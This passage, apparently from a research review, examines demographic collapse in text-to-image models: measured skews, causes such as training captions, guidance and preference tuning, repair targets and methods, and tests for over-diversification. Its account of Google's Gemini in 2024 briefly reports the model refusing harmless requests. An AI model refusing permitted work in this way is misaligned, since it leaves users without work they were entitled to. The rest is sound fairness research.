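| | Kolors: men | One neutral prompt in Chinese | Wei and colleagues |
| Possible prompt-level collapse | Imagen 2: one gender | Half of the prompts | *Imagen 3* |
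| | 4o image generation: one gender | 54% of one-person prompts | OpenAI |
| | FLUX.1 dev and Qwen-Image-2512: one gender | Emergencies | *EmergencyBias* |
| Ordinary skew | Imagen 3: light skin | 140 professions | *Imagen 3* |
| | 4o image generation: White people | Traits and jobs, one person | OpenAI |
| | FLUX.2 Pro and GPT Image 1.5: one gender | Emergencies | *EmergencyBias* |
| Close to balanced | Wan2.1: gender | One neutral prompt, English or Chinese | Wei and colleagues |
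| | Kolors: gender | One neutral prompt in English | Wei and colleagues |

Some verdicts depend on the threshold. DALL·E 3 and Hunyuan-DiT are both at about 90%, so a 95% threshold would make them cases of ordinary skew. Kolors's Chinese result, 99.7% men, would count as collapse under any reasonable threshold. The "possible" cases are uncertain because of sample size. Twenty images of one gender are compatible with a true share as low as 84%, Google's batch size is unknown, and the emergency samples were probably small.

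The White share was at least 70% for DALL·E 2, 90% for DALL·E 3, 67% for 4o image generation and 97% for GPT Image 1.5. Only the DALL·E 3 and 4o figures come from the same test. The other two come from different prompts and labelling methods, so the four figures don't form a reliable timeline and don't establish that OpenAI's models relapsed after an apparent improvement in 2025.

The same model can give very different results from one test to another. Wei and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew 17% women, while Onoda and colleagues, who used other prompts, found it close to even on gender.

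*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* is better designed for comparing generations because it used the same prompts on 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. Of its 51,300 images, 21,060 come from prompts that left out race or nationality, sex, or occupation. Each system generated five images per combination, for a total of 560 with sex left open but only 80 with race left open. Eighty images can reveal a strong racial default, but five per prompt are too few to detect collapse within a single prompt.

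## Finding the cause of a collapse

An audit such as Balestri's can show that a model draws almost only White people, but not why. Variety can disappear at several stages between the collection of training images and the final picture. To find the stage responsible, an investigator first checks that the model can draw the missing group when a prompt names it. The investigator then changes one stage, keeps everything else the same and counts the people again.

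| Stage | How it can reduce variety | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some groups are rare, or their captions differ from ordinary prompts | Compare the model's output with its training data |
| Guidance | Sampling favours images that fit the prompt closely | Vary the guidance scale |
| Preference tuning | Training rewards the images that people rate highly | Compare the model before and after tuning |
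| Prompt revision | Software adds details about the person | Give original and revised prompts to the same image model |

Many studies of these stages measure only whether images become more alike in general, which is indirect evidence about demographic collapse.

### Training data

Image collections from the web contain far more people from some groups than from others. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label 35,347 people in a sample of Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned images. Men made up 63.6% of the people, White people 62.5% and people with lighter skin 79.7%. The sample contained 13,651 White men and 823 Black women.

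A model that copied these proportions would be skewed but not collapsed. If a model trained on similar data drew White people 96% of the time, something besides the training proportions would have to be narrowing its output.

Captions in the training data are one possible cause. Suppose a dataset shows 60 male and 40 female doctors. All the men are captioned "a doctor", but 36 of the women are captioned "a female doctor". That leaves 64 people captioned "a doctor", 60 of them men. A model that learned this proportion exactly would draw men 94% of the time for "a doctor", even though 40% of the doctors in its training data were women.

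*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's images with that of its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes, but that much of this apparent exaggeration came from comparing short, gender-neutral prompts with detailed training captions. Some exaggeration remained after the researchers accounted for this mismatch.

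Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, an open collection of web images. They measured how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular social categories. A straight-line fit on these figures predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the collection.

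This is direct evidence about demographics, but it concerns gender and how it varies between categories. A default shared by every category could shift the whole line without worsening the fit, so the result supports training data as a cause of stereotyping more strongly than as a cause of collapse across all prompts.

Where the training data are open, an investigator can test for a data cause in three steps:

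1. Select training images whose captions resemble the test prompt and do not name the attribute under study.
2. Label the people in these images with the same classifier as the people in the generated images.
3. Generate images without extra guidance and compare the two sets of shares.

If the training images and the generated images are both about 95% White, the training data are enough to explain the default. If the training images are 65% White and the generated ones 95%, the investigator has to look for another cause. Labour statistics cannot replace the training data in this test because, as Roos and colleagues point out, a gap between a model's output and the real world does not show whether the model exaggerated a bias or copied it.

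A match is only a correlation. Retraining the model on a rebalanced dataset would be a stronger test, but it would be very expensive for a large model.

### Guidance

Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another with an empty prompt. The sampler multiplies the difference between them by the guidance scale, *w*, and adds the result to the empty-prompt prediction. At *w* = 1 this gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger *w* pushes the image further in the same direction. (Some papers, including *How I Met Your Bias*, number the scale so that 0 means no extra guidance.)

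Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give the idealised result:

p_w(image | prompt) ∝ p(image) × p(prompt | image)^*w*

The first term is the probability of the image without a prompt. The second measures how well the prompt fits the image, and guidance raises it to the power *w*.

Suppose that 70% of the people a model draws without a prompt belong to group A and 30% to group B, and that the prompt fits every image of group A 1.2 times as well as any image of group B. The odds of group A are then (70/30) × 1.2^*w*.

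| Guidance scale *w* | Share of group A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 7.5 | 90% |
| 12.5 | 96% |

A small difference in fit can therefore turn a moderate skew into a collapse. But guidance does not always increase the larger group's share. If the prompt instead fitted group B 1.2 times as well as group A, group A's share would fall to 37% at *w* = 7.5.

By Bayes' rule, a prompt fits a group better when the group is more common with the prompt than without one. Suppose women are 61% of the people a model draws without a prompt and 55% of those it draws for some job at *w* = 1. Women are still the majority, but the job prompt makes them less common, so stronger guidance lowers their share further. At *w* = 7, the formula gives 22% women.

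Kim and colleagues found signs of this effect when they compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, with four prompt wordings each. In Stable Diffusion 3, higher guidance tended to raise the share of women only where that share was already above about 61%. In FLUX.2, the turning point was 63%. They attribute this to the models producing more women than men when given no prompt. When they tested this explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards "male" and leaving the user's prompt unchanged, the turning points fell to 52% and 50%.

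In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men for 96.2% of prompts about jobs that employ mostly men in the United States. It increased the share of women for only 39.6% of prompts about jobs that employ mostly women.

In a wider test with 33 occupations and five guidance scales, the share of women in FLUX.2's images varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points from one scale to another. At each model's most skewed settings, one gender made up, on average across occupations, about 94% of the images in FLUX.2 and 93% in Stable Diffusion 3. In a smaller test of Stable Diffusion 3 with four racial groups, the variation across scales was 20.2 points.

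These results show that guidance can reduce demographic variety as well as variety in general. But all the prompts named jobs, so the results apply mainly to prompt-level collapse. For guidance to cause a collapse across all open prompts, most of those prompts would have to fit the same group better than other groups. That is possible for race, since CLIP matched White faces to "a person" far more often than it did other faces, but it would need a separate test.

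Real samplers only approximate the formula, which describes a separate target for each level of noise. A sampler that follows those targets from pure noise to a finished image does not produce exactly the distribution the formula gives for finished images. The formula helps investigators understand the direction of the effect, but they have to measure its size.

To test whether guidance caused the collapse, the investigator generates one batch at a guidance scale of *w* = 1 and one at each of several higher values, with the same prompts, seeds and other settings. If 95% of the people are already White at *w* = 1, guidance did not create the default. If the share rises from 70% to 95% as *w* increases, guidance is a major cause.

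Low values of *w* matter most because Kim and colleagues found most of the change there. A test that varied *w* only between 5 and 10 could miss it. Images at low guidance can also be less clear, so a person should check some of the classifier's labels at each value.

Other sampling settings need to stay fixed too. Roos and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and models trained on deliberately skewed sets of digits and faces. They could raise or lower a model's bias by changing only its sampling settings, such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added along the way.

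### Preference tuning

After the main training, many developers tune their models on human preferences. People compare images, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the images it scores highly more likely. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of 18 open models on a public leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had some form of preference tuning, three had none, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

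The training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the best possible result under this trade-off:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model draws group A 70% of the time, and images of one group receive a reward 1 point higher than images of the other. With β = 0.25, the higher reward multiplies that group's odds by e⁴, or about 55.

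| Penalty strength β | Share of group A if A has the higher reward | Share of group A if B has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 4% |

Tuning can therefore make a model collapse onto a group that was originally a minority. This could explain defaults that neither web data nor common stereotypes would predict, such as SANA 1.5 generating 95% women, but confirming it would require comparing SANA before and after any tuning.

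#### Loss of variety in general

As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single image with the highest reward. The result is a Dirac delta, which gives the paper by Liu and colleagues its title.

The penalty does not fully prevent this narrowing in practice, because training calculates it only on images that the current model generates. Once the model stops generating a rare kind of image, nothing in the training signal brings it back.

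Liu and colleagues saw the range of images shrink steadily during tuning. Their alternative method, DRIFT, trains on a subset of images with similar rewards, adds noise to the prompt's internal representation and rewards differences between images. It produced 3.9% to 81.4% more variety than competing methods at the same level of reward, so some of the loss under ordinary tuning was avoidable.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two common tuning methods produced images that scored high for visual appeal but varied much less.

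Both papers measured variety as the average difference between images, without counting anyone's race, gender or age. They show that tuning can make images more alike, but not that it makes the people in them less demographically varied.

#### Loss of demographic variety

The reward models provide more direct evidence. Mannering and colleagues began with the human judgements behind them. They told 47 participants that the faces they would rank were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference, then rated how attractive each face was.

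The researchers then compared the two real photographs in each set, which should have been of similar technical quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other, even when asked about image quality (*p* = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced some of the ratings.

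To see whether reward models had the same tendency, the researchers edited 100 photographs, aiming to change one of 40 attributes at a time, and had five reward models score the resulting 16,000 images. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. Youth came second for PickScore, at 0.56. For ImageReward, the correlation with attractiveness was weaker, at 0.30. The editing software may have changed several attributes at once, so these correlations may partly reflect attributes other than attractiveness.

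Mannering and colleagues also tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a smaller model that generates only faces. An automatic predictor rated faces from both as more attractive after tuning. For the smaller model, their supplement compares the demographics of 1,000 images made from the same seeds before and after tuning with PickScore. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-White faces commonly became White. This directly tests tuning's demographic effect, but on a model that does not take text prompts.

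Another of their tests left the image model unchanged and used ReNO, a technique that adjusts an image's starting noise step by step to raise its reward. The test applied ReNO to 300 faces from the text-to-image model PixArt-α, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. ReNO changed 61 faces from male to female and 3 from female to male. The classifier labelled every face White both before and after, so ReNO could not have caused that racial default.

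An experiment on race has to start with images of people of several races. To get these, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, searched for starting noise that made a model draw a particular group for a neutral prompt, such as an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". When they then applied ReNO, White people nearly always stayed White, but 89.2% of the non-White people became White with HPS as the reward model, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

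In a control experiment, the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, and non-White people mostly stayed non-White. This weakens the objection that the search had found unusual noise, so any large change might have returned the image to the model's default. But the race labels came from a version of CLIP, and HPS is a modified CLIP model, so the labeller and the reward model could share some errors.

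Researchers gave reward models sets of similar images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) also examines gender and ethnicity biases in human preference data and in the reward models trained on that data.

The results on gender are less consistent. In tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which used prompts such as "a doctor", ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men. In a test by Mannering and colleagues, which used prompts for a face, HPSv2.1 mostly turned men into women. An investigator therefore cannot assume which gender a reward will favour.

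ReNO shows the direction a reward pushes individual images. It does not show how far a tuned model would move, because tuning changes the model itself and usually includes a penalty. Measuring that requires checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after tuning. Both should generate images from the same prompts and seeds with the same guidance. A table of how many depicted people changed from each group to each other group is more informative than the group totals, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

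If the developer released only the final checkpoint, an outsider can still tune a similar open model or score matched images with the reward model. Either test would show whether tuning is a plausible cause, but not how much it contributed.

#### Selection without tuning

Reward models can also reduce variety without changing the image model. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that developers use these models to filter training data and to choose the best of several generated images.

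Suppose a service makes four images and shows the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. In an extreme case, the reward model scores every image of group A above every image of group B. If the image model draws group A 70% of the time, the user will see group A 99.2% of the time, because the user sees group B only when all four images show it (0.3⁴ = 0.8%). Counting the people in all four images would reveal the selection effect.

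### Prompt revision

Software that rewrites the user's prompt can increase variety by naming different groups, or reduce it by always describing the same kind of person.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* tested this stage with WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts. The set started with 280 everyday English prompts, such as "a living room". The researchers added a country or territory to each prompt and translated the prompt into a language used there, for 31 combinations of place and language across 15 languages. They collected revised prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

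The revisions often added the same few details regardless of the subject. For the three Swiss combinations and others with similarly narrow vocabularies, 77% to 96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words. The revisions added snow and birch trees to Finnish prompts, even those about politics or advertising, and pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian prompts.

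To find out whether the revisions changed the images, the researchers gave original and revised prompts to two open models with no revision stage, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. They kept all other settings the same. This part of the study used GPT Image's revisions of English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

A vision-language model then described the images. The researchers scored how narrow and repetitive each country's distinctive vocabulary was in these descriptions, with 1 as the maximum. Revising the prompts raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia only with the revised prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models added details such as bindis even without revision.

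This is good evidence that revision can cause cultural stereotyping, since only the prompt changed. The study does not measure demographic collapse, because its scores cover objects, clothes and scenery, and it does not report the share of people from each group.

Two of the published examples suggest that prompt revision could either narrow or widen the range of people depicted. Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a man and a woman on a beach, which ruled out a same-sex couple. DALL·E 3 expanded "a family" into an East Asian mother, a White father and three children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. One revision of each prompt is not enough to tell how often either system adds such details.

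Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured demographics in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*. One model described an image, another drew a new image from the description, and the cycle repeated. The people depicted tended to become younger for prompts about both activities and emotions, and more female mainly for prompts about emotions. The descriptions could have affected who appeared, but so could the image model, which took part in every cycle. The descriptions also came from images instead of short user prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence about prompt revision.

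A test for demographic collapse would have four steps:

1. Submit the same open prompt at least 100 times and save each revised version.
2. Count how many revisions name a gender, race, skin tone or age, and which ones.
3. Give the original prompt to an open image model 100 times, then give it each revised version once, using the same seeds.
4. Compare the people in the two batches.

If 95 of the revised prompts specify a White person, the collapse begins in the text. If the revised prompts don't specify race but nearly all the service's images show White people, the image model is the more likely source. Baum and Villasenor's 20 DALL·E 3 images of "a successful person" fit the second pattern.

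The fourth step is still necessary when no revision names a group, because mentions of clothes, places and activities can also change who appears. But its result applies to the open model, and the service's own image model may respond differently to the same text.

### When several stages contribute

A collapse may have more than one cause. Suppose a model draws group A 70% of the time without a prompt. With the same 1.2-to-1 advantage in fit as before, guidance at *w* = 7.5 multiplies the group's odds by about 3.9, and preference tuning multiplies them by another 2.7. If the effects are independent, the group's final share is 96%.

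| Change | Share of group A | Odds of group A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 24.9 to 1 |
| Start from an even split | 91% | 10.7 to 1 |
| Remove the preference tuning | 90% | 9.2 to 1 |
| Reduce guidance to *w* = 1 | 88% | 7.6 to 1 |

When the share is near 100%, it is better to compare odds than percentages. Each change lowers the share by only 5 to 8 percentage points, which might make all three causes look minor, but measured by odds, each change removes more than half of the imbalance.

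The stages also interact. For example, tuning changes the predictions that guidance compares, so guidance may affect the tuned model differently from the original. With an open model, the investigator can check this by testing each checkpoint at low and high guidance.

### What outsiders can learn about closed products

Outsiders studying a closed product can measure the images and sometimes read the revised prompts, but they usually can't see the training data, earlier checkpoints or any discarded images. They often can't change the guidance scale or find out whether the model uses guidance.

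Access to revised prompts also varies. The services in the WORLDVIEW study returned them through their APIs, but users of the web versions could not see them. The researchers had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 its API began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt. With GPT Image 1.5, the researchers could choose which language model revised the prompts.

An outsider could therefore partly test Balestri's result by submitting "a person, photorealistic" to GPT Image 1.5 several hundred times with each of two revision models and saving the revised prompts. If the White share changed with the revision model, the revised prompts would be at least part of the cause. If the share stayed near 97% and the revised prompts never mentioned race, the cause would probably be the image model or a hidden selection step. Only OpenAI could then separate the effects of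 training data, tuning and selection.

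## Judging whether a repair has worked

Before repairing a collapsed model, a developer has to decide what mix of people it should draw. The developer could move a model that draws only White people towards equal shares of every racial group or towards the make-up of some population, and a repair that succeeds by one standard can fail by the other. Some repair methods leave this decision open. *FairGen* (2025), for example, can steer a diffusion model towards any chosen mix but treats the definition of a fair mix as outside its scope.

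### Choosing the target

**Equal shares** need no population statistics and make every listed group visible. But they match no real population, and they depend on how many groups are listed, since each racial group's share is 20% with five groups and 14% with seven. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that automated audits often adopt equal shares without justifying them well.

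One way to judge a repair is to compare the demographics of the people in the model's images with census figures. World figures suit a product with users everywhere, and national figures suit one made for a single country. The drawback is that small groups stay rare, and in some countries a model could pass while drawing almost everyone from one group. A model matched to China's population, for example, would draw Han Chinese people about 91% of the time.

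Using an occupation's actual demographic make-up as the target gives realistic pictures of working life, but it also carries existing inequality into new images. If almost everyone in a job is a woman, a batch could be almost entirely female and still match the target. Many prompts have no suitable statistics. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) decided against using arrest records as the target for "a person suspected of a crime" because those records partly reflect how the police work.

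OpenAI eventually hopes to use the user's location as the standard for open prompts. This could make images more relevant, but users may be making pictures for people elsewhere, and members of a local minority would rarely see people like themselves. A place named in the prompt is a better guide. Baum and Villasenor argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the mix of people typical of each city, wherever the user is.

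Letting users set their own target mix makes the choice of target explicit, but most people who type "a doctor" will not specify a mix, so the model still needs a default. Nizam and Davis also warn that someone could use a tool that lets users set the mix to exclude groups.

OpenAI said in its 2025 comparison of DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation that the data did not imply a single "correct" balance, but this doesn't make collapse a matter of taste. The table compares two batches of images with five possible targets. One batch is 96% White, like Balestri's Gemini images, and the other is 67% White, like 4o's images of individuals. The last three targets are invented.

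| Target | White share in the target | Batch that is 96% White | Batch that is 67% White |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 11% | 85 points too high | 56 points too high |
| Equal shares of five groups | 20% | 76 points too high | 47 points too high |
| A country | 60% | 36 points too high | 7 points too high |
| An occupation | 80% | 16 points too high | 13 points too low |
| A town | 95% | 1 point too high | 28 points too low |

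The 96% batch has far too many White people for every target except the town. The 67% batch has too many or too few, depending on the target.

A target also needs a limit on how far results may deviate from it. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", which measures the distance from an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also sets such a limit. They found that most studies set no limit. Naik and Nushi, whom they cite, used a band of ±5% around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell inside it.

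A narrow tolerance band around the target requires a large batch of images. With 50 images per prompt, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% would still miss a 50% target by more than five percentage points about half the time. With 400 images, it would miss by that much about 4% of the time.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest repair adds words to the prompt without changing the image model. In spring 2024, Baum and Villasenor saw DALL·E 3 do this when a request contained "a group of". It expanded "a group of rich people" into a description of a "diverse group", but added nothing similar for "rich people". Even with "diverse" added, slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed a varied group.

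The method that Nizam and Davis published in April 2026 replaces the vague word "diverse" with quotas:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, the statistics for a place, or a mix of their own.
2. If the target needs statistics, a language model looks them up and returns them with sources and a confidence score. If it finds nothing reliable, the program uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, unless the user has set another fallback.
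3. The language model writes a version of the prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin".
4. The program divides the images among these versions. A group with a 20% target gets 10 images out of 50.

Nizam and Davis tested the method on 30 occupations, with 50 images per occupation before the repair and 50 after. They sorted skin tones into light, medium and dark bands, then summed the squared differences between each band's share and one third. This error is 0 for an even split and 0.67 if everyone falls in one band.

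| Model | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

In images of high-status jobs from Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, the share of people with the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%.

Two older methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, made the same model worse, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin, so the repair had produced a new collapse. Nizam and Davis suggest that training captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, which would make "dark skin" a much stronger instruction than "light skin".

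The direction of their own result is convincing, but the exact shares are less certain because they measured skin tone with the individual typology angle, which gave the right tone for only a quarter of the images in *TrueSkin*. They also did not check whether naming a group changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings. The image model keeps its old default, so the collapse would return if a developer removed the rewriting step.

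### Retraining the model to cover more groups

MultiMaxPO, which Onoda and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the image model itself. It rewards an image for showing a group that the other images in its set do not show clearly.

Suppose the model makes three images for one prompt, and CLIP scores how well each matches two of the groups:

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
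| Image 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Image 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Image 1 has the best score for Black, 0.5 above the next best, so it gets a credit of 0.5. Image 3 gets 0.4 for Asian in the same way. Image 2 gets no credit for either group. Training then makes images with high total credit more likely. The full method generates 16 images per prompt and averages these credits over many smaller sets of *k* images, where *k* is the number of groups.

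If every image belongs to exactly one group, this method rewards the model for raising the expected number of groups in a set of *k* images. That number is the sum of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* over all groups, where *q* is a group's share. A small increase in *q* raises the group's term at a rate of *k*(1 − *q*)^(*k*−1), which is greatest for rare groups. In this test, 57% of the people Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew were White and 3% were Black. In sets of five images, a small increase in the probability of drawing a Black person therefore raises the expected number of groups about 25 times as much as the same increase for a White person. The sum is highest when all groups are equally common, so the method pushes the model toward equal shares unless the developer weights the groups differently.

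Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,080 prompts for an unspecified person and tested on 200 occupations, with 16 images for each. The table gives the Fairness Score for race, where 1 means equal shares.

| Labeller | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before and after | FLUX.1-dev, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, also used in training | 0.42 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | 0.29 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.29 |
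| FairFace | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.39 → 0.58 |

The gains were smaller for FLUX.1-dev, which was trained on only an eighth as many images. In one run with Stable Diffusion, the share of images FairFace classified as White fell from 57% to 27%. The Black share rose from 3% to 8%, a large relative gain but still well short of 20%.

The method can only increase how often a model draws groups that it already draws. SANA 1.5 drew no Black people in 1,000 images, so the method would have little or nothing to reward.

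### When a repair goes too far: Gemini in 2024

Over-diversification means varying people's attributes where the prompt or its historical setting has fixed them. Google's Gemini app became the best-known case soon after it began drawing people in February 2024. Manila Bulletin's *Google rows back AI image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024) describes one user's results for "a 1943 German soldier": one White soldier, one Black soldier and two women of colour. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that the app also drew the US Founding Fathers as people of colour, and that some users struggled to get it to draw White people at all. On 22 February, Google paused the app's ability to draw people.

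The next day, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan still defended variety for open prompts, such as someone walking a dog. But a prompt for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting should produce what it describes. Critics and defenders of the feature could both accept that rule, though they might disagree about which prompts are open.

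Gemini's image feature used Imagen 2, which generated people of only one gender for half of the prompts in Google's test. A product can therefore over-diversify some requests even though its underlying model has narrow defaults, so a tester has to check both the product and the model.

Google's chief executive promised staff "robust evals" and better launch processes, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). Google began bringing back images of people that August with Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* cites technical changes, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

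### Testing for too little and too much variety

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem by asking DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw 756 groups of participants in historical events, with and without an added request for diversity. They then checked which of seven racial groups each image correctly included or left out.

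DALL·E 3 was right for 65% of these judgements without the request for diversity and about 57% with it. When a language model first looked up the group's real make-up on Wikipedia and added it to the prompt, accuracy with the request rose to about 69%.

DivBench, a set of 60 prompts, tests for both failures (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, *Beyond Overcorrection*, July 2025). Twenty prompts leave the person's demographics open, 20 specify gender and 20 specify race. Precision is the share of drawn groups that the prompt allows, and recall is the share of allowed groups that the model draws. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table calculates these scores for two prompts, using DivBench's four racial categories.

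| Prompt | Groups allowed | Groups drawn | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "farmer" | All four | Western only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "farmer" | All four | All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "viking" | Western | Western only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "viking" | Western | All four | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with nine models. Most of the models had high precision, but their recall varied widely. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall and F1 despite over-diversifying more than the others, so F1 alone would not reveal its main fault. The best repair for Stable Diffusion 3.5 used a language model to decide which attributes each prompt left open, then rewrote the prompt. This improved recall without lowering precision.

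Some of DivBench's labels are disputable. It treats "president of the united states" as male because no woman has held the office, although a user might want a fictional president. It also lists "olympic medal winner" as a prompt with a fixed race. Its scores record which groups appear but not how often, so a nearly collapsed batch could have perfect recall if one image in 100 is enough for a group to count.

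OpenAI's 2025 test covers only over-diversification. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation, and calculated how often the people had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%. The newer model also drew a wider range of people for open prompts, so greater variety did not have to reduce historical accuracy.

A high score on historical prompts can also be a symptom of collapse, because a model that drew only White men would get the Founding Fathers, popes and Vikings right. The test should include prompts that call for people of different races and genders, such as "samurai", "Maasai person" and "nun", and testers should report its result alongside the results for open prompts.

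### A retest in seven checks

The tester first writes down the target and tolerance, then runs the old and repaired versions with the same prompts, seeds and settings.

| Check | What to test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Wordings, jobs, scenes and languages that the developer did not use for the repair | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Specified people | "a Black teacher", "a white veterinarian" | The wrong person, or a refusal |
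| Historically fixed people | Prompts that fix many different groups | People who do not fit the setting |
| Image quality | Open prompts, and prompts without people | Worse images, a poorer match with the prompt, or people added to landscapes |
| Joint attributes | Combinations of race, gender and age, for each prompt and overall | Missing combinations, such as older Black women |
| Within-group similarity | Faces within each group | The newly included people all look alike |
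| A second labeller | The same images | The gain appears only with the first labeller |

MultiMaxPO was less effective on held-out prompts. When Onoda and colleagues reworded the occupation prompts, for example to "a portrait of a" followed by the job, the gain in Stable Diffusion's FairFace score for race fell from about 0.28 to 0.11.

Training FLUX.1-dev for gender balance on prompts for an unspecified person did not improve the balance in its images of occupations, where the share of men stayed at 65%. A competing method raised that share to 71%. The original model generated 91% women for a sample of the training prompts, so training pushed it towards generating more men, who were already the majority in the occupation images. Training on a separate set of occupations did improve the balance.

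Repairs that do equally well on group shares can still differ in image quality. Weak Guidance brought Stable Diffusion's FairFace score for race to 0.74, close to MultiMaxPO's 0.77. But Weak Guidance also lowered the score for how well images matched the prompt from 0.222 to 0.156, while with MultiMaxPO that score was 0.225. MultiMaxPO also did not add people to images of objects or landscapes.

Within-group similarity needs a baseline, because some embeddings give certain groups higher similarity scores even in real photographs. If the old model rarely generated a group when the prompt didn't name one, the tester can compare the repaired model's faces with those the old model generated when the prompt named that group.

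A second labeller matters most when the first was used in training, since the model may have learned to produce images that the first labeller classifies as more varied but that look much the same to people. As Onoda and colleagues increased the set size *k* from 5 to 13, the score from CLIP rose from 0.66 to 0.70, but the scores from FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL fell slightly. CLIP also labelled 212 of 500 real White faces as Latino, so mislabelling could account for some of the apparent variety.

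The gain held in a stricter test that used only images on which all three labellers agreed, where the average score rose from 0.28 to 0.70. But all three labellers are automatic, so human labels for a sample of images would still be valuable.

### A better headline with a failed check

Onoda and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover ten combinations of race and gender. FairFace's labels for the 200 held-out occupations gave these results:

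| Check | Before | After | Model with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Score, all images together | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Average number of combinations in 16 images | 4.48 | 4.62 | 8.1 |
| Prompts that included the rarest combination | 13.5% | 23.8% | 81% |
| Prompts that included all ten | 0% | 0.2% | 7% |

The headline score improved a great deal, and image quality stayed about the same. But a set of 16 pictures of people in the same job showed hardly any more kinds of people than before, on average across the 200 occupations.

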